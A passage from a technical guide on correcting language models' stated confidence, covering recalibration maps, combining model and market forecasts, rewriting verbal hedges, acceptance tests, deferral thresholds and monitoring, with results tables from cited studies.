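| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 (0.732) | 0.138 (0.671) | 0.135 (0.684) | 0.138 (0.662) |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 (0.742) | 0.135 (0.679) | 0.133 (0.686) | 0.137 (0.673) |

The calibrator raised AUROC for all four models, which a map of the stated number alone could not do. But its Brier score was only 0.003 to 0.004 better than that of isotonic regression. The comparison also favoured the calibrator, because it learned from the 7,824 training questions, while Platt scaling used only the validation set and worked on raw probabilities instead of log-odds. For Qwen3 32B, averaging ten runs gave a better AUROC than the calibrator. Dai and colleagues did not apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression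 to the averages, which would have been a stronger baseline and taken fewer resources.

The calibrator had its clearest advantage on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market it had not been trained on. For Qwen3 32B, the uncorrected Brier score was 0.238. The old Platt map worsened it to 0.251 and the old isotonic map to 0.244, while the calibrator improved it to 0.228. Some of what the calibrator had learned about the questions themselves still applied to this new market.

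Its variance also predicted large errors more reliably than the models' stated confidence in their forecasts. But on the original test set, the human forecasts had a Brier score of 0.061, less than half that of any corrected model. Where a market price or crowd forecast is available, a practitioner should start from that.

### Adding a model to an existing probability

A model that forecasts worse than a market can still improve the market's forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, write the combined forecast as

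$$h=g+\lambda(f-g),$$

where $g$ is the external probability and $f$ the model's. If the market says 70%, the model says 55% and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. With $d=f-g$ for the disagreement and $e=g-y$ for the market's error, the best weight and the resulting gain in Brier score are

$$\lambda^*=-\frac{\mathbb E[de]}{\mathbb E[d^2]},\qquad \text{gain}=\frac{(\mathbb E[de])^2}{\mathbb E[d^2]} .$$

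Combining the model's forecast with the market's helps if the model tends to differ from the market in the direction that corrects the market's errors. Suppose two equally common kinds of event happen 80% and 60% of the time. A market gives both 70%, while a model gives them 60% and 30%. The model is much worse, with an expected Brier score of 0.265 against the market's 0.210. But it goes further below the market on the less likely events, so a weighted average that puts 0.18 on the model and the rest on the market improves the score to 0.207.

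Tiwari and colleagues estimate the weights from earlier questions with known outcomes. Their "competence gate" gives the model more or less weight depending on the external source, rather than switching it on or off. It fits one set of weights to all sources together and another to each source separately, then blends them. For a source with $n$ resolved questions, the source's own weights make up $n/(n+50)$ of the blend, so the two sets count equally at 50 questions. Isotonic regression then recalibrates the result. Every step uses only outcomes that were available when the forecast was due.

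The main test covered 4,974 yes-or-no questions and four open models, which had no web search and did not see the external forecast:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Best combination of the models alone | 0.0873 |
| External forecast after Platt scaling | 0.0757 |
| External forecast and models, one set of weights | 0.0743 |
| Competence gate | 0.0732 |
| XGBoost, a flexible machine-learning method | 0.0730 |

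The gate improved the corrected external forecast by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), and more flexible methods had no statistically clear advantage over it. The improvement was 0.0048 for the crowd-forecasting platform INFER and 0.0004 for Polymarket, where it could have been due to chance. The models' total weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was a similar 0.0023, but its interval included zero.

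The models were more useful when they forecast independently. Showing them the external probability reduced the possible gain from combining forecasts, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A practitioner who plans to combine forecasts should therefore ask for the model's forecast before showing it the market's.

### When the corrector becomes a forecaster

A correction that uses the question can add evidence that the model lacked or ignored, as well as remove bias caused by how the forecast was obtained. For example, if a source's questions usually resolve to no, an offset for that source may correct the model's general lean towards yes, or it may supply the base rate. The score improves in both cases, and the fitted offset is the same. Asking for the forecast in different ways while holding the evidence fixed can help distinguish the two.

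Dai and colleagues tested how much their calibrator could predict by itself, by training a version without the initial forecast. The table sets its Brier score beside those of corrections that used the forecast:

| Input to the correction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast only, with isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.138 |
| Question only | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Question and stated forecast | 0.126 | 0.136 |

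Given only the question, the small model scored better than either large model's uncorrected forecast and almost as well as Llama's corrected one. Adding Llama's forecast improved the small model's score by just 0.004, while adding Claude's improved it by 0.014 and raised its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.744. Llama's "corrected" forecast is therefore largely the small model's own prediction.

Someone who only wants the best forecast can accept gains from the corrector's own knowledge, but has to validate the corrector as a forecaster. It may have learned facts about a particular period that later become false, and its training data may contain outcomes from the test period. Someone who wants to know how well a language model forecasts should use a correction based only on the model's stated number, since any further gain could come from the corrector's knowledge.

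In either case, the simpler correction is the baseline. A practitioner can fit Platt scaling, then add penalized offsets for a few groups chosen before looking at the outcomes, and keep the offsets only if they improve the Brier score on new questions. A corrector that takes the full text as input needs thousands of resolved questions, and it should be tested alongside a version without the model's stated confidence.

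## Correcting confidence expressed in words

Many models write "probably" or "I am fairly sure" instead of a number, so Platt scaling has no log-odds to adjust. A practitioner can still treat each phrase as its own bin, count how often the answers marked with it are right, and report that frequency as a number. If the output stays in words, calibration depends on what the reader takes them to mean. If 70% of the answers marked "probably" are right, the phrase is calibrated for a reader who takes it to mean 70% but overconfident for one who takes it to mean 85%.

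### What a phrase means to its readers

Literature reviews summarized in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person is fairly consistent in how they read a word such as "likely", but that people differ widely. Even specialists disagree about their own field's vocabulary. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 4.9% of radiologists took "possibly" to mean a probability of at most 5%, 17.6% took it to mean 10–25%, and 16.9% took it to mean 25–75%.

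*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found that most probability phrases had a similar average meaning in different contexts, but some averages differed by up to 25 percentage points. Most of this variation was in phrases that stand for 30% to 80%, where many corrected confidences fall.

Asking a language model what probability a phrase conveys is a poor substitute for asking people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 phrases. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher probabilities. On average, they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with about 37% for people.

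### Replacing one phrase with another

Wang and colleagues represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), a broad hump centred on 50%, while "exactly even odds" would be a narrow spike at the same place. They then redefine the expected calibration error (ECE) so that each answer counts partly in every bin. If $w_{nm}$ is the share of answer $n$'s distribution that lies in bin $m$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the observed frequency in the bin is

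$$\hat r_m=\frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}} .$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE, with the total weight in each bin replacing the number of answers.

The redefined error also counts disagreement between readers. Suppose a model marks every answer "maybe" and is right half the time. If every reader takes "maybe" to mean 50%, the ECE is zero. If readers' interpretations follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, the ECE is 0.19, because a reader who takes "maybe" to mean 30% or 70%, for example, is 20 points off. A correction map can remove this part of the error only by using a more precise phrase.

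The correction itself has five steps:

1. The practitioner chooses a list of phrases and a distribution for each.
2. The model answers questions with known answers and picks a phrase from the list each time.
3. For every pair of phrases, the software calculates how much the calibration error would change if the second replaced the first.
4. An optimal-transport algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to move quantities from one set of places to another, decides what share of each phrase to replace. A penalty discourages large changes in how often each phrase appears.
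5. The software makes these replacements in new answers.

The correction might change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". Choosing that 30% at random can worsen the Brier score even when it corrects the average confidence. Suppose people read "likely" as 80% and "maybe" as 50%, and the answers marked "likely" are right 71% of the time. After the change, the average reading is also 71%, but the answers changed to "maybe" are right just as often as those still marked "likely". Across all the answers originally marked "likely", the expected Brier score is 0.011 worse than with no change. Wang and colleagues chose settings that make such splits rare, so most phrases have a single replacement.

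Wang and colleagues first applied the method to radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports and treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. The X-ray reports were overconfident about edema (fluid build-up), and the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". This improved both the calibration error and the Brier score on held-out reports. Radiologists can follow such advice more easily than an instruction to multiply log-odds by 0.6, though the study did not test whether they would follow it.

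They also tested three leading models of 2024 on school science questions (SciQ) and on TruthfulQA, with 12 phrases to choose from. Here, they converted each phrase to the average of its distribution and used ordinary ECE. The table shows the scores before and after replacing phrases, alongside the scores from Platt scaling of the same averages.

| Model | Questions | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with Platt scaling |
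|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0.19 to 0.18 | 0.17 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.22 to 0.10 | 0.28 to 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciQ | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.22 to 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.25 to 0.04 | 0.30 to 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SciQ | 0.17 to 0.06 | 0.22 to 0.19 | 0.19 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.28 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.21 | 0.20 |

The method helped wherever the phrases were badly calibrated but hardly helped the two models that were already well calibrated on SciQ. The corrected phrases still contained little information on TruthfulQA. GPT-4o was right on 35% of those questions, so stating 35% confidence every time would score 0.23, only slightly worse than the 0.21 for the corrected phrases.

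GPT-4o supplied both the 12 phrases and their distributions. When the phrases and meanings came from a survey of 123 people instead, its uncorrected error on TruthfulQA, by the redefined measure, was 0.37 rather than 0.26. Wang and colleagues conclude that letting the model use its own vocabulary works better. But the survey is the more relevant standard for human readers, because a model can be well calibrated by its own definitions and still mislead people who understand the phrases differently.

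### Rewriting the whole answer

Swapping phrases works when the model picks one from a list. Ordinary prose is harder, because a sentence such as "I think it was probably Canberra, though I would check" contains several cues at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a method that rates and rewrites the whole sentence:

1. Three small language models each rate how confident the answer sounds, three times, and the software fits a beta distribution to the nine ratings. It can also start from token probabilities or from agreement between 20 sampled answers.
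2. Platt scaling corrects the distribution's mean. The sum of its two parameters, called the *concentration*, stays the same. A high concentration means that readers agree closely.
3. The software searches a list of hedging expressions, each with its own distribution, for the five closest to the corrected one.
4. Another language model rewrites the answer using those expressions as a guide, without changing its meaning.

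For example, an answer that sounds 90% sure with a concentration of 10 corresponds to Beta(9, 1). If Platt scaling lowers the mean to 62%, the target becomes Beta(6.2, 3.8). When the researchers gave the rewriting model only the target distribution, without the expressions found by the search in the third step, it preserved the meaning equally well but left a larger calibration error.

The paper also introduces a measure called *Faithfulness Divergence*, which is meant to capture how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. It treats the readers' distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ as a prior belief, updates it with the outcome $y$, and multiplies the size of the update by the concentration:

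$$\text{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}\big(\text{Beta}(\alpha+y,\;\beta+1-y)\,\|\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower is better. An answer read as 80% with a concentration of 10 gets 0.12 if it is right and 1.80 if it is wrong. With a concentration of 5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.63, because the readers were less united in their belief.

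The researchers say that the measure is not a proper score, and a short calculation shows that it rewards excessive hedging. When readers agree closely, an answer read as $\mu$ gets about $(1-\mu)/(2\mu)$ if right and $\mu/(2(1-\mu))$ if wrong. The expected value is lowest when the log-odds of $\mu$ are half the true log-odds. An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore has the lowest expected value when it sounds only 67% sure.

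The researchers tested five open models from different families on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading-comprehension test SQuAD 2.0. They fitted Platt scaling to the first 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives the redefined ECE, averaged over the models.

| Questions | Original answers | Model told to hedge when unsure | Rewritten, starting from wording | Rewritten, starting from token probabilities | Rewritten, starting from agreement |
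|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.131 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.203 |

Telling the models to hedge achieved little. Rewriting answers based on their original wording reduced the error by about 40%, but mostly by making all the answers sound less certain. The rewritten answers had an AUROC of 0.53 on MMLU and 0.49 on SQuAD 2.0, so the new hedges hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Basing the rewrite on agreement instead raised the AUROC to 0.64 and 0.59, because agreement adds information that the wording lacks.

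The gains were smallest on MMLU, where the original answers were already closest to calibrated. When wording was the starting point, average Faithfulness Divergence on MMLU fell by only 11%. It rose slightly for Gemma 4 31B, from 1.05 to 1.08, and nearly doubled for GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.58 to 1.12. On the other two benchmarks, the average fell by about 60%. The lowest average for any model after rewriting was 0.46. An answer read as 50% with a concentration of 10 scores 0.48 whether it is right or wrong, so even the best results were about as good on this measure as hedging every answer at 50%.

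Language models also took the place of human readers. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), but a rank correlation can't reveal a general upward shift like the one Petridis and colleagues found. The same three models rated both the expressions in the list and the rewritten answers, so an error in their rating of a phrase would go unnoticed. Before relying on such a system, a practitioner should have some of its actual readers give a number for the confidence each rewritten sentence conveys.

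### Expressing 62% with five phrases

In the running example, Platt scaling turns the three stated levels into 48%, 62% and 80%. Suppose a service can use only five phrases, which its readers take on average to mean 10% ("very unlikely"), 25% ("unlikely"), 50% ("about even"), 75% ("likely") and 90% ("very likely"). The 48% answers become "about even" and the 80% answers become "likely". The 62% answers fall almost exactly halfway between these two phrases.

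| Wording of the 62% answers | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for all three levels | 0.0002 | 0.0156 | 0.2022 |
| "About even" | 0.0031 | 0.0144 | 0.2063 |
| "Likely" | 0.0005 | 0.0081 | 0.2100 |
| A sixth phrase that readers take to mean 60% | 0.0013 | 0.0156 | 0.2033 |

Either phrase merges two groups of answers, which lowers resolution. "Likely" is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02 against 0.055 for "about even", but it loses almost half the resolution and has the worse Brier score. A phrase-replacement method that minimizes only calibration error would still select "likely", so the Brier score is the safer criterion for choosing a phrase.

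Adding a sixth phrase in the right place restores the lost resolution, but only if readers can tell it from its neighbours. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its choice of phrases on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, which is a reasonable starting point. Wang and colleagues found that calibration suffered when models had too many phrases to choose from, as well as too few.

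The table uses the readers' average interpretation of each phrase, but individual readers differ. If their differences are independent of the outcomes, readers' average Brier score is worse than the average interpretation's score by the variance of their interpretations. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people's best estimates of "likely" had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, or a variance of 0.017. If interpretations of both phrases in the example varied that much, readers would score about 0.223 on average, compared with 0.227 for someone who took the model's uncorrected numbers at face value. Disagreement over the words would therefore cancel most of the benefit of the correction.

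### Showing the number, the phrase or both

Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range for the probability phrase in the sentence.

| Presentation | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% |
| Phrase with a link to a table of meanings | 39% |
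| Phrase with the range in a pop-up note | 40% |
| Phrase with the range in brackets | 66% |

Only about half the people given a link or pop-up note ever used it. Readers also took "likely", which officially means 55–80%, to mean about 73%. A service that followed the official table and wrote "likely" for 62% would therefore sound about 11 points too confident.

When a sentence gives a probability as both a number and a phrase, the number should come first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Jenkins and colleagues in which "unlikely [20% chance]" led people to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range. With "20% chance [unlikely]", their answers were spread evenly around the correct one.

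A number can be ambiguous if readers don't know what it refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. "There is about a 62% chance that this answer is correct" avoids these misreadings better than "Confidence: 62%".

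Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw one chatbot answer. The answers came with no indicator, a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), hedging language with sources, or another format. High confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and the format did not detectably change this effect. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a label than with a percentage, which is an improvement only if the answers deserve that trust. Differences between formats disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

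With repeated use and feedback, people can learn to correct the numbers themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, and told them the outcome each time. With an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten of 50. The task was easier than judging a real language model, because someone who knew the AI's pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Still, people can learn to adjust for consistent numbers, and changing those numbers without notice could mislead them. A user who has learned the running example's correction would read a newly corrected 80% as 62%, so a service should announce when it starts correcting its numbers.

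One experiment seems to count against showing corrected confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw the same probabilities after a log-odds correction, and a third saw only the predicted category. The correction improved the AI's reliability term from 0.036 to 0.005, but only the people who saw the original probabilities became better calibrated. Their reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

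The novices were right on only about 70% of the cells and had been far too certain. The cautious AI brought their certainty closer to what their own skill justified, whereas the corrected AI was rightly very certain. The novices did not learn which cells were harder, since their ability to tell the two types apart improved about as much in all three groups. The final test measured what they had learned, not how well they decided with the AI's help. Someone who has to act on an answer still needs the corrected probability, and the researchers recommend keeping it available even where a teaching tool also shows a more cautious number, openly labelled as cautious.

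## Checking the correction and recognizing when it fails

A fitted map almost always improves the score on its own calibration set, so that score is poor evidence that the map will help with new answers. A practitioner should test it on fresh outcomes before using it and keep testing afterwards, because a change in the model or the questions can make a good map harmful.

### An acceptance test

The practitioner first freezes everything that affects the corrected number: the model version, the prompt, the map and any limits on extreme values. The test then has five parts:

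1. Score the stated and corrected numbers on questions that played no part in fitting the map, choosing its type or defining groups. For event forecasts, these questions should be later than the calibration set.
2. Compare the Brier scores answer by answer. The correction passes if the 95% interval for the improvement lies above zero, both against the stated numbers and against a constant forecast equal to the accuracy in the calibration set.
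3. Report the reliability term and resolution separately. Reliability should improve, and resolution should not fall by more than noise can explain.
4. Repeat the comparison within groups chosen in advance, such as subjects or languages.
5. When comparing several systems, fit the same type of map to each, using the same number of outcomes.

The second part uses a paired difference. If an answer has stated confidence $s_i$, corrected confidence $g_i$ and outcome $y_i$, the difference is

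$$d_i=(s_i-y_i)^2-(g_i-y_i)^2 .$$

The improvement in Brier score is the average difference between each answer's squared error before and after correction. If the answers are independent, its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of answers. Suppose 1,000 fresh answers repeat the pattern of the running example, where Platt scaling turns 60%, 80% and 95% into 48%, 62% and 80%. The improvement is 0.025, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.034. Treating the two Brier scores as if they came from different answers would widen the interval to between 0.003 and 0.047. With only 100 test answers, even the interval based on paired differences would include zero.

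The correction improves on a constant confidence of 68% by 0.015 (0.008 to 0.023). A correction that doesn't beat the constant may still improve on the stated numbers, but a user could get the same benefit from knowing the model's accuracy.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. With ten independent groups and 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval will miss the true value. Using 99.5% intervals lowers that chance to about 5%.

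Expected calibration error (ECE) can't replace this test because it can be low even when a model's confidence hardly varies. In Shen's experiment, Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.051 on the ARC science questions after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The reading-comprehension results in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* show why every system should get the same correction before they are compared. On the DROP test, one trained model had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.59, while a version with different initial training had an ECE of 0.136 and an AUROC of 0.76. The first also had the better Brier score, 0.133 against 0.165. But a correction map could remove much of the second version's calibration error, whereas no increasing map could make the first version rank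 answers as well as the second. The two would have to be compared after correction to determine which is more useful.

### Tests based on decisions

A team that knows how much loss each type of error causes can test the decisions directly. In the running example, accepting a wrong answer loses 3 units and rejecting a correct one loses 1. Correction cut the user's total loss from 760 units to 580, a reduction of 0.18 per answer (paired interval 0.11 to 0.25).

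A service whose users have different costs needs a score that covers many thresholds. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score for this. For a user with threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and declining to answer earns nothing. The user accepts an answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. Averaging the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

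$$U(s,y)=\begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] \displaystyle\int_0^s\!-\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its derivative is zero at $s=p$, so stating the true chance maximizes the expected score, which makes the score proper. A weighted version that emphasizes high thresholds for safety-critical uses is also proper.

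The penalty for a wrong answer grows quickly as confidence nears 100%. An error loses 0.81 at 80% confidence, 2.05 at 95% and 3.62 at 99%. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where an error loses 8.21, so the result for a model that often states 100% depends heavily on the cap. In the running example, the average score is 0.251 for the stated numbers, 0.315 for a constant 68% and 0.340 for the Platt-corrected numbers.

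All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA's factual questions, so declining every question would have scored better. The score also distinguished models that were similar on other measures. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688 and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral scored −1.26. Llama had stated near-certainty in more of its wrong answers.

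The researchers then fitted isotonic regression to 1,000 questions for each of five models and tested it on 1,000 others. The fourth column below gives the score from stating the model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, calculated from the accuracies in the main test.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Constant forecast | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.886 to 0.036 |
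| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.642 to 0.060 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.607 to 0.017 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.681 to 0.015 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.841 to 0.018 |

Correction stopped the models' stated confidence from encouraging very harmful decisions. But the corrected scores are about the same as a constant forecast would get, so the stated confidence added almost no information beyond the models' low accuracy. This isn't visible from the improvement in ECE, which fell from 0.886 to 0.036 in one case.

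Changing the prompt improved Llama's score without using any known outcomes. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with probabilities and used the most likely one, the score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, which is still below zero. They did not report fitting a correction to these improved probabilities.

### Certifying a threshold

A threshold may have produced few errors on past answers by luck. Shen's deferral certificate accounts for this by putting an upper limit on the error rate for the questions the system answers itself instead of deferring to a person.

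Suppose $n$ calibration answers reach the threshold and $k$ of them are wrong. The limit is the error rate $R$ at which seeing $k$ or fewer errors would be just barely plausible:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}R^{\,j}(1-R)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{m}.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact bound for proportions. Shen sets $\delta$, the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, at 5%. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds, $m$, corrects for picking the best-looking one. The procedure chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the permitted error rate. If none qualifies, the system defers every question.

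With 200 calibration answers and 20 candidate thresholds, a system qualifies to answer every question under a 20% error limit only if at most 24 of the calibration answers (12%) are wrong. For a 10% limit, at most 8 (4%) can be wrong.

The same calibration set can serve for both fitting the Platt map and choosing the threshold. An increasing map doesn't change which groups of answers a threshold can accept, so those groups don't depend on the outcomes. Isotonic regression uses the outcomes to decide which confidence levels to merge, so the guarantee doesn't cover it when both steps use the same set.

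Of the 22 combinations of model and test, three qualified at 20%:

| Model and test | Share of questions answered | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Most of the others failed because the model was wrong too often and its confidence was not informative enough to identify a safer subset of answers. Only three combinations had an overall error rate below 20%, and AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 for all of them. The certificate can also reject an adequate system. Gemma 3 12B was wrong on only 10.8% of the ARC test questions but did not qualify, probably because it happened to make a few more errors on the calibration questions.

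The small calibration set mattered most at the 10% error limit, where no combination qualified. Qwen2.5 14B was wrong on about 8.2% of the ARC questions, which is within the limit. But with 20 candidate thresholds, showing that the error rate is below 10% would take roughly 2,200 calibration answers at that observed rate.

The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same population. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose thresholds on ARC for a 20% error rate and applied them to TruthfulQA. Three of the five models had no certified threshold on ARC, so their thresholds must have relied on observed error rates. For the last column, Shen fitted temperature scaling separately to each test.

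| Model | Error rate with stated numbers | Error rate with corrected numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.6% | No answers reached the threshold |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.6% | 20.9% |

Every model exceeded the limit when its stated confidence was left uncorrected. Correction removed most of the excess for Gemma 3 12B, which then answered 34.8% of the questions instead of 99.4%. It could not help Llama, whose confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. Correction also required known outcomes from TruthfulQA, and anyone who has those can certify a new threshold instead of borrowing one.

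### Signs that a map is failing

Some failures show up in the stated numbers before any outcomes are known, while others appear only in the scores.

| Failure | Visible sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of topics | The share of each topic shifts, or groups have errors in opposite directions | Collect outcomes for the new topics and refit, by group if necessary |
| Changed model or prompt | Stated numbers jump on the same fixed questions | Stop using the old map and start a new record |
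| Too few examples | Refitting to random resamples of the calibration set gives very different maps | Use a simpler map or collect more outcomes |
| Nearly identical stated values | One or two values cover most answers, and resolution is near zero | Change the request or add another signal |
| Leaked outcomes | Resolution drops sharply on questions that opened after the map was fitted | Remove the affected questions and refit |
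| Bias in the opposite direction | Corrected numbers score worse than stated ones on recent outcomes | Find out what changed, then refit |

The same model can need a very different correction when the mix of topics changes. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 0.97 leaves a stated 95% almost unchanged, while 8.94 lowers it to 58%. Ma and colleagues found that maps for token confidence transfer asymmetrically between datasets, so if a map fitted on one dataset works on another, that doesn't show that a map fitted on the second will work on the first.

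The correction should be tested again after any prompt change, even one that looks harmless. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points, and post-hoc calibration brought the ECE down to 0.09 or less. This shows that correction can work with either prompt, but not that the same correction would work for both.

Wu and colleagues tested isotonic regression on GPT-OSS-120B with calibration sets of different sizes. The model's ECE after correction was 0.060 with 1,000 examples, 0.093 with 100, 0.063 with 50, 0.137 with 25 and 0.239 with 10. The model answered only about 12% of the questions correctly, so a set of ten examples would typically include one correct answer. ECE was probably lower with 50 examples than with 100 by luck, which is a reason not to judge a sample size from one draw.

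*On the Pitfalls* uses the *effective number of values* to detect when a model gives nearly all its answers the same confidence. This number is $\exp(-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the share of answers with value $i$. For the three levels in the running example, it is 2.8. One model trained to give confidence from 0 to 9 chose a single value for 83% of its mathematics answers, and its effective number was about 2.

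A reversed bias is easy to miss because the correction may have worked well for months. The fixed coefficient of √3 helped one forecasting system but hurt a later one because it no longer suited the forecasts. Cox's regression can detect this mismatch when applied to the *corrected* forecasts, because its slope then moves away from 1.

### Monitoring and refitting

Without waiting for outcomes, a practitioner can check the share of unreadable responses, the distribution of stated numbers and the mix of topics every week. Resubmitting the same 50 to 100 questions each week also helps. A consistent shift in the numbers the model states for them suggests that the model or the surrounding software has changed, even if the provider hasn't announced a change.

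As outcomes arrive, the practitioner repeats the paired Brier comparison and compares the number of correct answers with the number that the corrected confidences predict. If the corrected numbers are calibrated and the answers independent,

$$z=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-g_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i(1-g_i)}}$$

should usually lie between −2 and 2. For 200 new answers in the proportions of the running example, the map predicts about 136 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 6.3. An alarm at three standard deviations would therefore go off at 116 or fewer, or at 155 or more.

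For frequent checks, a limit of three standard errors is better than a limit of two. If each weekly check uses a separate set of answers, a limit of two would cause more than two false alarms a year, while a limit of three would cause about one every seven years. Errors in different groups can cancel out in the total, so large groups need their own checks.

The outcomes must be representative. If people check only the answers that the system accepts, they learn nothing about the answers it rejects, and the threshold may stay too high without anyone noticing. Checking a random sample of rejected answers avoids this. For event forecasts, each check should cover all questions with deadlines in a given period.

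A practical rule for refitting has three parts:

- After a change to the model, prompt, answer format or number of averaged runs, retire the map at once. With fewer than about 50 new outcomes, fit only a shift.
- After an alarm, look for grading errors, leaks and changes in the questions before refitting. If something has changed, fit the new map only to data from after the change.
- Without an alarm, refit when the number of outcomes has doubled, and adopt the new map only if it beats the old one on fresh answers.

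Refitting the correction after every bad week would mostly fit noise. Keeping the original stated confidences lets you test any new correction on past answers and undo a bad update.

### Correcting the number or training the model

Training can change how a model chooses its confidence numbers, so it can improve the ranking of answers, which an increasing map cannot do. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model with a version of the Brier score. If the model can state any whole percentage $i$ and gives it probability $q_i$, the loss for an answer with outcome $y$ is

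$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2 .$$

The expected Brier score of the number the model is about to write is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to the true chance that its answer is correct. The method needs only one answer per question and a label for whether that answer is correct.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and tested them on five datasets. The averages were:

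| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 to 0.108 | 0.592 to 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 to 0.287 | 0.616 to 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 to 0.188 | 0.522 to 0.681 |

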